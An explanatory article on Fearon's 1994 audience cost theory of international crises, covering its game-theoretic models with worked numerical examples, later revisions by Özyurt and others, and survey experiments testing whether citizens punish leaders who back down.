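# James Fearon's 1994 theory of audience costs in international crises

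## Why does a threat need a cost to be believed?

Audience cost theory aims to explain how governments in a dispute come to believe or disbelieve each other's threats of war. Its standard statement is *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), an article by the political scientist James Fearon, then at the University of Chicago. Fearon argued that a leader who escalates a public dispute and then backs down suffers a political penalty at home, called the audience cost. A leader who does not intend to fight therefore has a reason to avoid a public confrontation, so staying in one gives rival governments some evidence that the leader is willing to fight. The theory belongs to a body of work that uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to explain why wars happen.

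### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War costs even the winner something, so two governments that foresee a war ought to be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Fearon illustrated this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two players who have to divide $100. If they cannot agree, they can go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off. More generally, let p be the probability that state A would win, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to the two sides, as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer any division that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B to war, at least if neither side enjoys gambling. Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range.

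Fearon thought that only two explanations for why states fight really work. One is that a state may not trust its rival to keep to a deal later on. The other, which matters here, is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve (its willingness to fight rather than concede the issue) that its rival does not. A state that doesn't know its rival's limit has to guess how much to demand. A bigger demand brings more if the rival accepts it, but it also makes war more likely. Unless the state is very afraid of war, its best demand carries some risk of one, even if both sides agree exactly on who would win.

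Fearon considered whether state B could lower the risk of war by announcing what it would fight for before state A makes its demand. If tough words led A to demand less, B would use them whatever its real intentions. A knows this and ignores them, so announcements that B can make without penalty change neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

His historical example is July 1914, when Germany was backing Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it was also just what a bluffing Russia would have said, and it had little effect in Berlin. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, meanwhile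 had something of his own to hide. He did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking London directly what Britain would do, and the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. (Some historians think that Germany wanted the war, in which case better information would have helped less.)

### What a cost does to a bluff

If words without a cost persuade nobody, a resolved state needs a costly signal, which is an action that an unresolved state would find too costly to imitate. The signal need not be costly for an honest sender, because what matters is the cost that a dishonest sender would bear (Yoder 2026, *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*).

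Slantchev (2014) gives a simple numerical example in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. A challenger can leave things as they are, which is worth 0 to both sides, or threaten an adversary. If the adversary concedes, the challenger gets 10 and the adversary gets −10. If the adversary resists and the challenger backs down, those payoffs are reversed. The challenger is either resolved or unresolved, and the adversary cannot tell which. War is worth −12 to an unresolved challenger, so it backs down if the adversary resists. War is worth only −1 to a resolved challenger, so it fights. The adversary would get −15 from a war with a resolved challenger, so it wants to concede to that type and call the other's bluff. It therefore resists unless it thinks the chance of facing a resolved challenger is at least 80 percent.

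The table gives the challenger's payoffs for three kinds of threat.

| Threat and type of challenger | Adversary concedes | Challenger backs down | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free threat, unresolved | 10 | −10 | −12 |
| Free threat, resolved | 10 | −10 | −1 |
| Cost paid at once (11), unresolved | −1 | −21 | −23 |
| Cost paid at once (5), resolved | 5 | −15 | −6 |
| Cost of backing down (6), unresolved | 10 | −16 | −12 |
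| Cost of backing down (6), resolved | 10 | −16 | −1 |

Suppose that threats carry no cost and that half of all challengers are resolved, meaning they would fight rather than back down. If the adversary always gave way, every unresolved challenger would bluff. Only half the threats would then be genuine, and the adversary should resist them all. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, unresolved challengers bluff a quarter of the time and the adversary resists half the threats. A quarter of all cases end in war, although both sides would have preferred the status quo.

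The threat itself can also be costly, for example because it requires moving an army. If it costs the unresolved type 11, even a successful bluff leaves that type with −1, so it does not threaten. Only resolved challengers threaten, so the adversary believes them and there is no war. A smaller difference in cost between the types lowers the chance of war without eliminating it. If the threat costs the unresolved type 7 and the resolved type 5, unresolved challengers bluff as often as before, but the adversary resists only 15 percent of threats and the chance of war falls from 25 to 7.5 percent.

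In the last two rows, which are the ones that matter for Fearon's theory, the challenger is penalized only for backing down. Backing down is now worth −16, which for the unresolved type is worse than war. Suppose there is a 45 percent chance that the adversary is ready to fight, and that it otherwise gives in. Slantchev's payoffs for war with an adversary that is ready to fight are −15 for the unresolved challenger and −5 for the resolved one. Without the penalty, a bluff is worth 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = +1 to the unresolved challenger, so it bluffs. With the penalty, the same threat is worth 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 15 = −1.25, so it makes no threat. The resolved challenger expects 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 5 = +3.25 either way, because it would never back down. Only resolved challengers make the threat, so an adversary that does not want to fight is right to concede.

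A public threat separates resolved challengers from unresolved ones only if the chance of meeting a determined adversary is high enough. If that chance were 20 percent, the unresolved challenger would make the threat too, but it would no longer be bluffing, because the threat would have made backing down worse than fighting. The cost of backing down can thus deter a leader from bluffing or make a leader who would have bluffed willing to fight.

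### From Schelling's commitment to Fearon's signal

The second of these effects was familiar long before 1994. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

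Schelling saw governments doing something similar with public opinion. National representatives, he wrote, often make public statements "calculated to arouse a public opinion that permits no concessions". The tactic requires publicity, since nobody can punish a concession without knowing both the original position and the final outcome. A government without a public of its own may therefore try to keep the talks secret. He also noted that a democracy and a totalitarian government may differ in their ability to bind themselves this way, and that if both sides do it, they can end up in positions neither can leave.

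That is a good part of the later theory, but Fearon put private information at the centre. The house buyer's trick changes the buyer's incentives without anyone having to learn anything, so it works even on a seller who knows exactly what the house is worth to the buyer. Fearon instead modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, a game in which each side waits for the other to quit. Audience costs grow as the public confrontation goes on, so each further step is a little more dangerous for a leader who would rather not fight, and each side learns about the other from how long it stays in.

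Fearon's model, like most in this literature, treats the disputed good as indivisible. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008) modelled public commitments over a good that the two sides can divide, as they can most territory, and found that leaders then use these commitments as bargaining leverage, which greatly weakens their value as signals. A leader may commit publicly to get a larger share, so the adversary learns less from the commitment about that leader's willingness to fight.

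An audience cost is the extra domestic damage a leader suffers for making a threat and then backing down. If two leaders both end up without a disputed province, but only one had threatened war over it, the audience cost is the damage that leader suffers at home beyond the loss of the province. The people who inflict it need not be voters. Fearon's list of historical audiences includes kings, rival ministers, opposition politicians, Senate committees and communist politburos. Mass publics join the list only from the middle of the nineteenth century, when mass media could inform them. The claim that democracies have stronger audiences is separate from this definition.

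### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) sorted costly signals into two kinds. A leader ties hands by creating a cost that he will incur only if he fails to carry out the threat or commitment; audience costs are the main case. A leader sinks costs by incurring them immediately, whatever happens afterwards, as when a government spends money on moving troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, identified two more kinds. Instalment costs arise in the future regardless of what the sender does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Recoverable costs are incurred now, but the sender can recover them by carrying out the threat. In Quek's experiments, sunk, hand-tying and instalment costs made a signal more credible than a costless one only when they were high, while recoverable costs helped even when they were low.

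Fearon analysed one game for each of his two kinds of signal and got two results. The first is that leaders never bluff in equilibrium, meaning that nobody creates or incurs the cost and then fails to respond to a challenge. Some bluffing survives a moderate sunk cost in Slantchev's example because he fixes the cost of the signal, while Fearon's leaders choose how large a signal to send. Resolved leaders can therefore send one large enough that unresolved leaders would not gain by imitating it. When leaders tie their hands, a penalty for backing down that is large enough to impress the adversary is also large enough to make the leader prefer fighting to retreat.

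The second result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. A leader who sinks costs loses them even if no challenge comes. A leader who ties his hands loses nothing when the threat works, but he can no longer back down easily, so if the adversary challenges him anyway, they fight.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from the crises of the Cold War that actual leaders do not like that trade, because they care too much about being able to stay out of the wrong war. The ranking also depends on treating sunk costs as pure waste. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on military mobilisation, has a model in which spending that also prepares a state for war can be the better signal, particularly for a cautious government that doubts its threat will work.

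Fearon saw a difficulty in the first result. The reasoning that rules out bluffing seems plausible, and governments should be able to follow it, yet some leaders do bluff. He left unexplained why the logic fails in some real cases.

Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) may offer part of an answer. Political scientists had used mobilisation as the standard example of a sunk cost, and Fearon had doubted in 1994 that its expense worried leaders enough to reveal much. In 1997 he acknowledged that pure cases are rare and that arming also improves a state's chances of winning. Slantchev built a model around that second effect. In it, mobilisation sinks costs, because the money is gone whatever happens, and also ties hands, because the troops make victory likelier and so make fighting more attractive relative to giving in.

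A simple version of his model, in which attacking first brings no advantage, shows how. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total forces mobilised. Suppose a state values a territory at 0.5 and would lose 0.3 by fighting for it. With equal forces, war is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the state would rather back down and get 0. If it triples its forces while its rival's stay the same, its chance of winning rises to three quarters and war is worth 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.075. The state would now rather fight, even with no audience to punish it for backing down. The money spent on the troops doesn't affect this choice because it is lost either way.

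But the rival can mobilise too. In Slantchev's full model, the state that holds the territory mobilises first, without knowing how highly its challenger values the territory, so it cannot tell how large a force would make the challenger back down. Slantchev found that bluffing is possible in equilibrium, contrary to Fearon's result for the two pure kinds of signal. He also found that a state unsure of its opponent may mobilise too little to make the opponent back down, and both may then prefer war to capitulation. Because any government with an army can commit itself by mobilising, he concluded that the theoretical case that democracies have a special ability to signal is weaker than it had seemed.

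## How does the 1994 model work, and what does it show?

In Fearon's model, two states compete for an indivisible prize worth v to each. Time is continuous, and at every moment each state can escalate, back down or attack. Escalating just means staying in the confrontation a little longer. The game ends as soon as one state backs down or attacks.

A state that backs down at time t loses the prize and pays an audience cost of c·t, where c is the speed at which its audience costs grow. Its rival gets v. If either state attacks, there is a war, and each state i loses w_i. This cost of war is a net figure, the losses a state expects from fighting less whatever it expects to win. A stronger army therefore lowers it, and so does a stronger interest in the issue. (Fearon wrote the war payoff as a negative number. The positive cost used here follows Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation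 in Crisis Bargaining*, which restates the game and then revises it.)

Each state knows its own cost of war but knows only the probability distribution F of its rival's cost, where F(x) is the chance that the rival's cost is below x. Game theorists call each possible cost a type, so a state with a cost of 3 and the same state with a cost of 8 are two types of one player.

In Fearon's model, escalation itself carries no penalty, and only the state that backs down incurs audience costs. In the ordinary war of attrition, as the economist Jeremy Bulow describes it in lecture notes, every player, even the winner, loses something for each unit of time it fights. A state in Fearon's model that will never back down can therefore wait without penalty. It does so as long as its rival might still back down, because it would then win the prize without a war.

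### If neither side had secrets

Suppose the prize is worth 10, each state would lose 6 in a war, and both states know this. State 1's audience costs grow at a rate of 2 per unit of time, and state 2's at a rate of 1. From time 3 on, state 1 would rather fight than back down, while state 2 doesn't reach that point until time 6. If the crisis reached time 3, state 2 would therefore have to give in and incur an audience cost of 3. State 2 expects this, so it gives in at time 0, when its audience cost is still zero.

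Özyurt proves that when two states differ only in how fast their audience costs grow, the only equilibrium is one in which the state whose costs grow faster gets the prize without a crisis. The model produces escalation, and sometimes war, only when there is private information.

### How quickly states give up

Once costs of war are private, take a type of state 2 that intends to back down at some point. By waiting a little longer it adds to its eventual penalty at speed c_2. But state 1 might quit in the meantime, and then state 2 would gain the prize and also escape the penalty of c_2·t that it has already built up. State 2 is indifferent between quitting now and quitting slightly later if

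λ_1 · (v + c_2·t) = c_2, which gives λ_1 = c_2 / (v + c_2·t).

Here λ_1 is state 1's quitting rate, the chance per unit of time that it backs down, given that it has not done so yet. If state 1 quit more slowly than λ_1, every type of state 2 that meant to quit would do so immediately, and if it quit faster, they would all wait. The same argument with the states swapped gives λ_2 = c_1 / (v + c_1·t).

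Each state's quitting rate therefore depends on its rival's audience costs, not its own. This is normal in games of this kind, where each side's behaviour has to keep the other willing to mix between staying in and quitting. If state 1's audience costs grow quickly, staying in is risky for it, so it will stay only if state 2 is quite likely to quit. With v = 10, c_1 = 2 and c_2 = 1, state 2 initially quits at a rate of 0.2 and state 1 at 0.1. By time 3 the rates have fallen to about 0.13 and 0.08, because both sides now have more to gain from the other's retreat.

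### The horizon

After some time T, called the horizon, neither state backs down. Both states must stop backing down at the same time, because a state that knows its rival will never back down gains nothing by waiting. If it is going to back down, it does so at once.

At the horizon, a type of state i would rather fight than back down if its cost of war is below c_i·T. These types never quit, and all types with a higher cost of war have quit by then. The cost of war doesn't affect when the higher-cost types quit, because none of them will ever have to fight. Of these, a type that would lose 9 in a war is no more likely to quit early than one that would lose 8.

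Two conditions then determine the horizon. For each state, the share of types that never quit must equal the share still in the crisis at time T:

F(c_i·T) = (1 − q_i) · v / (v + c_j·T).

The fraction v / (v + c_j·T) is the probability that state i, if it does not concede at the start and then quits at the rate above, is still in the crisis at time T. The other term, q_i, is the probability that state i concedes at the start, before either state has incurred an audience cost. Only one state can do this with positive probability, because if both might, each would wait an instant to see whether the other did.

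### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not Fearon's. Let v = 10, let each state's cost of war be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and let c_1 = 2 and c_2 = 1. If state 1 makes no concession at the start, its condition is 2T/10 = 10/(10 + T), so T is about 3.66. The audience cost of backing down at T is then about 7.3 for state 1 and 3.7 for state 2, so 73 percent of state 1's types never quit, compared with 37 percent of state 2's.

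Gradual quitting removes exactly the other 27 percent of state 1's types, so state 1 does not need to concede at the start. For state 2, gradual quitting removes only 42 percent of the types that enter the crisis, too few to leave only 37 percent. State 2 therefore has to concede at the start with probability 0.37. If it did not concede at the start, state 1 would have to concede with a negative probability.

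If the crisis continues, war follows when both states are types that never back down, which has a probability of 0.73 × 0.58, or 0.42. Otherwise, the crisis ends when one state backs down. State 1 does so with probability 0.21 and state 2 with probability 0.37.

The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one thing at a time. The last three columns apply only to crises that continue past the opening moment.

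| Case | Horizon | Concession at the start | State 1 backs down later | State 2 backs down later | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_1 = 2, c_2 = 1 | 3.66 | State 2, 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Same, but state 2's cost of war is between 0 and 5 | 3.09 | State 1, 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| c_1 = c_2 = 1, war costs 0 to 10 | 6.18 | None | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| c_1 = c_2 = 2, war costs 0 to 10 | 3.09 | None | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

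### Why power stops mattering once the crisis starts

In the second row, state 2 has become much stronger, or cares much more about the issue, and everybody knows it. State 1 now makes the immediate concession. But if the crisis continues, state 2 is still nearly twice as likely as state 1 to back down.

Known strength and known interests affect which state gives way at the start and when the horizon comes. After the start, which state is more likely to back down depends on their audience costs, because F does not appear in the quitting rates. Fearon meant this when he said that observable capabilities and interests have "no direct effect once a crisis begins", and that the state with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

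Strength still helps. State 2's overall chance of getting the prize without a war rises from 13 to 34 percent when it becomes stronger. Nearly all of the increase comes from concessions at the start, so a historian who studied only the confrontations that became public would miss most of it. When those early concessions are counted, state 1 gives way more often than state 2 in the second case (34 percent against 28), even though state 1 has the stronger audience.

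The result also requires both states to put the same value on winning peacefully. If state 1's prize were larger, state 2 would quit more slowly, because a smaller chance of state 2 quitting would be enough to keep state 1 in the crisis. The value a state puts on winning peacefully therefore does affect behaviour during the crisis, in a direction few people would expect.

### Fewer steps of escalation, but not less war

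In the last two rows, the states are equally sensitive to audience costs. Only the product of c and t enters the payoffs, so doubling c for both states makes the same crisis run twice as fast. The horizon falls from 6.18 to 3.09, and nothing else changes. In both rows, the audience cost of backing down at the horizon is 6.18, 62 percent of each state's types never back down, and the chance of war is 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38.

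Fearon's model implies that two states with strong domestic audiences need fewer steps of escalation to signal their resolve, but not that a crisis between them is less likely to end in war. The risk of war is lower when audience costs rise faster for one state than for the other. If we count disputes that end at the start, the chance of war is 38 percent when the two rates are equal, 27 percent when state 1's rate is twice state 2's, and 8 percent when it is ten times as high. The chance is so low in the last case because state 2 concedes at once 82 percent of the time.

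Higher stakes make a concession at the start slightly more likely, but they also make war more likely if the crisis continues. If the prize in the first case is worth 20 instead of 10, the chance that state 2 concedes at the start rises from 37 to 41 percent, and the chance that a continuing crisis ends in war rises from 42 to 59 percent.

In the model, a state does better if its own audience costs grow faster, which Fearon took as a reason for both democratic and authoritarian leaders to want strong audiences. But the benefit is relative, so if both sides double their audience costs, neither gains. The amount of war also depends on how many disputes begin, which these examples take as given. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates the audience costs of different countries and finds that those with higher costs start disputes more freely, because their opponents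 are more likely to back down.

### How both sides get locked in

Every type in the example has a positive cost of war, so at the start each would rather hand over the prize than fight for it, but wars still happen.

Suppose two states would each lose 6 in a war, and their audience costs both grow at speed 1. Each stays in the crisis because the other might back down. By the horizon, at time 6.18, neither has done so, and both know that neither will. Each would now lose 6.18 by backing down and 6 by going to war, so they fight. If either had known at the start that the other would not back down, it would have conceded then and avoided the loss of 6.

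Political scientists call this lock-in. It complicates the claim that audience costs let leaders learn an adversary's true preferences. A state that stays in until the horizon has shown that it would now rather fight than retreat, but it may have preferred concession to war when the dispute began, since the confrontation itself can change its preferences. In the example with equal speeds of 1, no type would have chosen war at the start.

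Lock-in can also occur without private information, if leaders use public demands to get a better deal. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), Tarar and Leventoğlu show that when both sides do this, war can occur in equilibrium even though each side knows everything about the other. In Fearon's example of bargaining over $100, suppose that war is worth $30 to each player, and that each can publicly demand $60 but would then suffer a penalty worth $25 for accepting less. If only one makes the demand, the other does best to accept $40. If both make it, at least one of them must settle for $50 or less, which is worth at most $25 after the penalty, so that player prefers war. Both end up with $30, though they could have had $50 each without the demands. Tarar and Leventoğlu see this as a reason for governments to negotiate in secret.

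### Leaders who would never yield

In Fearon's model, a state refuses to quit only because its audience costs have come to exceed its cost of war. Özyurt adds leaders who would not back down whatever the costs, for example because they are convinced that no one at home would ratify a concession. Each state has such a leader with probability z. These resolved leaders keep escalating but never attack, although letting them attack late enough would not change the results. All other leaders are flexible and have the same known cost of war, w. A flexible leader can bluff by behaving like a resolved one, and the longer he does so, the more likely it seems that he is resolved.

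Let state 1 again be the one whose audience costs grow faster. There are now two ways for a state to reach the point where it will not quit:

- **Its audience cost reaches w**, so that it would rather fight than back down. State 1 gets there first, at time w/c_1.
- **All its flexible leaders have already quit**, so that anyone still in must be resolved. State 2 gets there first, because it quits faster and its staying in is therefore better evidence. The share of its leaders still in the crisis falls to z at time v(1 − z)/(z·c_1).

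Whichever state reaches its point first has the advantage, because the other then has to make some concessions at the start for both to stop quitting at the same moment. State 1 is first if w/c_1 is less than v(1 − z)/(z·c_1). The c_1 cancels out, which leaves

v/w > z/(1 − z).

Strong audiences help, as they do in Fearon's model, if the prize is large relative to the cost of war or if resolved leaders are rare, and otherwise they hurt. With v = 10, w = 5, c_1 = 2 and c_2 = 1, state 1 would rather fight than back down from time 2.5. If half of all leaders are resolved, state 2's reputation is complete only at time 5, so state 1 has the advantage and state 2 concedes at the start with probability 0.25. If 80 percent are resolved, state 2's reputation is complete at time 1.25, and state 1 concedes at the start with probability 0.1, because half of its flexible leaders give up immediately.

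This cannot happen in Fearon's version when both states draw their costs of war from the same distribution. The types that never quit are those with w_i below c_i·T, so there are more of them when audience costs grow faster. Özyurt lets some leaders be stubborn for reasons unrelated to the cost of war, so the number who never quit need not depend on how fast audience costs grow.

The revision matters mainly in minor disputes where the cost of war would be very high. In the example, more than two thirds of leaders would have to be unyielding before strong audiences became a handicap, which seems a lot. But if the prize were worth only a tenth of the cost of war, 1 in 11 would be enough. Özyurt suggests that this difference between disputes may be why governments use public threats selectively, and contrasts Britain's mild threats to Iran in the Abadan crisis of 1951 with its serious warnings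 to Argentina over the Falklands in 1982. The contrast fits his model, but the two cases differ in so many other ways that they are weak evidence for it.

His results also depend on what "higher audience costs" means. Suppose a state that backs down at time t incurs an audience cost of d + c·t, so it incurs d even if it retreats at the start. A higher d always helps the state. It brings forward the moment when the state would rather fight, and it lets the rival quit more slowly, so the rival takes longer to build a reputation. A higher c also brings that moment forward, but it makes the rival quit faster and so build its reputation sooner. Özyurt suggests that press freedom might raise c, since a freer press turns escalation into political pressure more quickly, and that d could represent the cost of mobilising troops. The second suggestion fits the model awkwardly, because a state incurs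 d only if it backs down, whereas money spent on mobilising is a sunk cost.

Özyurt's *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game* (2016) presents a later version in which leaders choose at the start between a hawkish stance, which raises the audience costs of backing down, and a dovish one. If only one of two otherwise identical states has this choice, it should be hawkish under the same condition as before, when v/w exceeds z/(1 − z). It then gains nothing by being more hawkish than necessary, whereas in Fearon's version raising c_1 from 2 to 10 more than doubled the chance of an immediate concession. A dovish leader does keep gaining from an even milder tone. If neither state can go to war, the dovish stance is always better, so in this model a hawkish stance can help only by bringing forward the moment when a leader would rather fight than back down.

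## Do citizens punish leaders who back down, and do adversaries expect it?

Fearon assumes that leaders who back down from a public threat suffer for it at home, and that the other government knows this. The obvious way to check is to look at what happened to leaders who backed down. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any.

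That result is hard to interpret, because leaders choose whether to risk the punishment. Imagine that half of all leaders would lose 30 points of public approval by backing down, and the other half only 5. If leaders in the first group avoid any threat they might not carry out, every retreat in the historical record comes from the second group, and a historian will measure an average loss of 5 points when the true average is 17.5. Some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason, according to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*.

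In Fearon's model, some leaders back down before the horizon, although the argument taken to its limit implies that leaders who face large audience costs never would. We should therefore find some punished leaders in history, though their punishments would tend to be milder than the ones that deterred other leaders from backing down.

### Tomz's experiments

*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) describes how survey experiments avoid this problem, an approach Tomz first published in 2007. The researcher decides at random which leaders back down, so the leaders' own caution cannot distort the comparison.

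Tomz's first experiment used a random sample of 1,127 US adults, surveyed in 2004. They all read about a country that had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied the attacker's strength, motives and political regime, and whether the invasion would affect the safety and economy of the United States. Half the respondents, the control group, then read that the US president stayed out, while the other half read that he threatened to use force but did not use it. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so the two groups judged the same outcome.

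Forty-nine percent of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33 percent of those who read that he stayed out. Tomz measures the audience cost as this 16-point difference (with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 22). In further experiments, he found that it was larger when the president had escalated further, for instance by also making a show of force before backing down.

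Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* why Tomz's respondents disapproved of a president who backed down. Of these respondents, 72 percent objected to the inconsistency of "saying one thing and doing another", or 61 percent excluding those who also thought the president incompetent. Most were worried about the country's reputation for resolve, while a minority simply thought that a president should be honest.

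### What are people punishing?

The reasons people give for disapproving of a president who backs down may not be their actual reasons. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that people can disapprove of an empty threat for two reasons. The president broke his word, which creates an inconsistency cost, and he threatened war, which creates a belligerence cost because some people dislike such threats whatever he does next. Tomz's comparison between staying out and backing down combines the two costs. To separate them, Kertzer and Brutger added a scenario in which the president makes the threat and carries it out.

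The difference matters for Fearon's theory because only the inconsistency cost discourages a leader from backing down. He has already incurred the belligerence cost by the time he has to choose between fighting and backing down.

Levy and colleagues added a fourth case, in which the president promises to stay out of the conflict and then intervenes. If people dislike inconsistency itself, they should punish this too. The experiment presented Tomz's invasion story to 2,226 Americans recruited online in 2014. The table shows the percentage who approved of the president's handling of the crisis. "New information" means that the president cited fresh intelligence and the agreement of military experts when he changed course.

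| President's first statement | Sends no troops | Sends troops |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to stay out | 51 | 41 (51 with new information) |
| Threatens force | 29 (65 with new information) | 53 |

A president who backed out of a threat scored 22 points lower than one who stayed out all along. A president who went in after promising to stay out scored 12 points lower than one who carried out a threat. If the penalty for breaking one's word is the same in both cases, these figures imply that presidents lost 17 points for inconsistency and 5 for making a threat, and gained 7 for sending troops. On that reading, most of the penalty for an empty threat is for inconsistency, the part that ties a leader's hands.

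Levy and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap between 22 and 12. Respondents were somewhat more likely to assume that a president who went in after all had learned something new, and they may have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". The smaller penalty, for backing in, is also less certain. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment, which again found a penalty for backing out but this time none for backing in. By the same calculation as before, the threat itself would then account for half of the penalty for an empty threat.

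Tomz also didn't compare the political cost of backing down with that of going to war, which is the alternative a leader faces in the middle of a crisis. Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed this out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* and ran two experiments that measured approval after every outcome, including war. In the table above, the president who fights after a threat is 24 points more popular than the one who backs down. But Levy and colleagues didn't tell respondents how the fighting went or how many soldiers died, both of which would matter to a president deciding whether to fight.

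### How leaders can escape

A president who threatened force and then cited new information for holding back had 65 percent approval, 14 points more than one who had stayed out from the start. This is a problem for the theory, because a leader who can always find such an excuse has not tied his hands. In a real crisis the opposition might dispute the excuse and the generals might not back it up, so the experiment probably makes punishment look easier to avoid than it is. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues found that new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty on its own.

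In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis doubt that voters are punishing inconsistency. They argue that the scenarios in earlier surveys confuse inconsistency with incompetence, meaning a failure to get the outcome that people wanted or expected. A respondent who reads only that the president backed down has to guess why, and may conclude that the president misjudged the situation. Nomikos reports in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a short account of the research, that approval fell by 28 percent for incompetence, much more than for inconsistency.

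To control what respondents assumed, the two researchers told some of them that the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. Approval for staying out then fell because the president had passed up a likely success, so backing down lost him less approval by comparison. The researchers also replaced the American president with a foreign leader in the standard story. Respondents disapproved of his empty threat too, although they should not have minded it if Americans punish empty threats to protect their own country's reputation.

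The foreign-leader test seems less decisive than Nomikos suggests, because an American can think that a foreign president has damaged his own country's reputation and disapprove of him for it. The point about competence is a stronger objection. If voters mainly care whether they got the outcome they wanted, they will not punish a leader for backing away from a war they never wanted, and an adversary who reads opinion polls will know that. Nomikos applies this to American threats against Iran in 2019, when a poll found that only 12 percent of Americans would support a pre-emptive attack. He also cites Kertzer and Brutger's finding that liberals care less about inconsistency than conservatives do, so the size of the penalty should depend on who a leader's supporters are.

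A leader may also be able to satisfy the public with less force than he threatened. *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (Shandler 2026) reports a survey experiment in which people judged a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. Respondents thought even minor cyberattacks with no lasting effect were forceful enough to fulfill his threat. Shandler welcomes the flexibility this gives leaders who want to de-escalate. But it should also make their threats less convincing, because an adversary who seems to be threatened with an air strike can expect a disrupted website instead.

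### Why would rational citizens punish at all?

Fearon briefly suggested that if citizens could write a contract for the leader who conducts their foreign policy, they would want to commit themselves to punishing him for escalating and then backing down. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz objected in 1999 that anyone who has played poker knows that bluffing is sometimes the right move, which makes it unclear why voters would punish a leader for getting caught at it.

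In *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) worked out which contract citizens would choose. In their model, two countries, Home and Foreign, share a divisible good worth 1. Home's leader can leave the shares as they are or demand more. If he demands more, Foreign offers a new division or chooses war, and the leader can accept the offer or fight. The winner of a war takes the whole good. Only the leader knows Home's chance of winning, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He suffers only part of the harm that a war does to each citizen, so he is too willing to fight. Staying in office is worth as much to him as the whole good.

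Citizens decide in advance how likely the leader is to keep his job after each outcome. They see whether he settled, but not on what terms. The following table applies the model to invented numbers. Home starts with a share of 0.4, and the leader's cost of war is half a citizen's. The middle columns give his chance of keeping office.

| Cost of war to each side | Citizens' policy | No demand | Settlement | War | Foreign's offer | Chance of war |
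|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Penalise war only | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | Best for citizens | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | Best for citizens | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the first row, the penalty for war is just large enough that the leader loses as much from war as a citizen does. That penalty would be the best policy if Foreign's offer were fixed. But the leader loses nothing by settling, so he makes demands even when his chance of winning is only 30 percent. Foreign knows that many demands come from weak leaders, so it offers only 0.4, which Home already has.

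In the second row, a leader who makes a demand and then settles has a 20 percent chance of losing office. He now makes a demand only if his chance of winning is at least 50 percent. Foreign takes his demand more seriously and offers 0.6. More leaders are content with that offer, so the chance of war falls from 50 to 30 percent.

So Fearon was right that citizens gain by treating a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down worse than one who never starts a crisis. In the model, this holds however destructive war is. The result also answers Schultz, because citizens still want some crises that end in a settlement. They punish settling to keep weak leaders from starting crises.

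Fearon's leaders, however, face no domestic penalty for fighting, whereas in the second row the leader who fights is more likely to lose office than the one who settles. Treating war more leniently than settlement is best for citizens only when war is costly enough, as in the third row. Twice the leader's own cost of war plus Foreign's cost must exceed what Home could still gain, which is 0.6 here. The leader then holds out for a large share, and Foreign gives it to him.

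If citizens can also see the terms of a settlement, they can do even better by dismissing any leader who accepts less than the most Foreign would concede to avoid war. Foreign then offers that amount, so there is no war and no leader is dismissed for accepting too little. The historical record would therefore contain no such dismissals, even though the threat of dismissal produced the favorable settlements.

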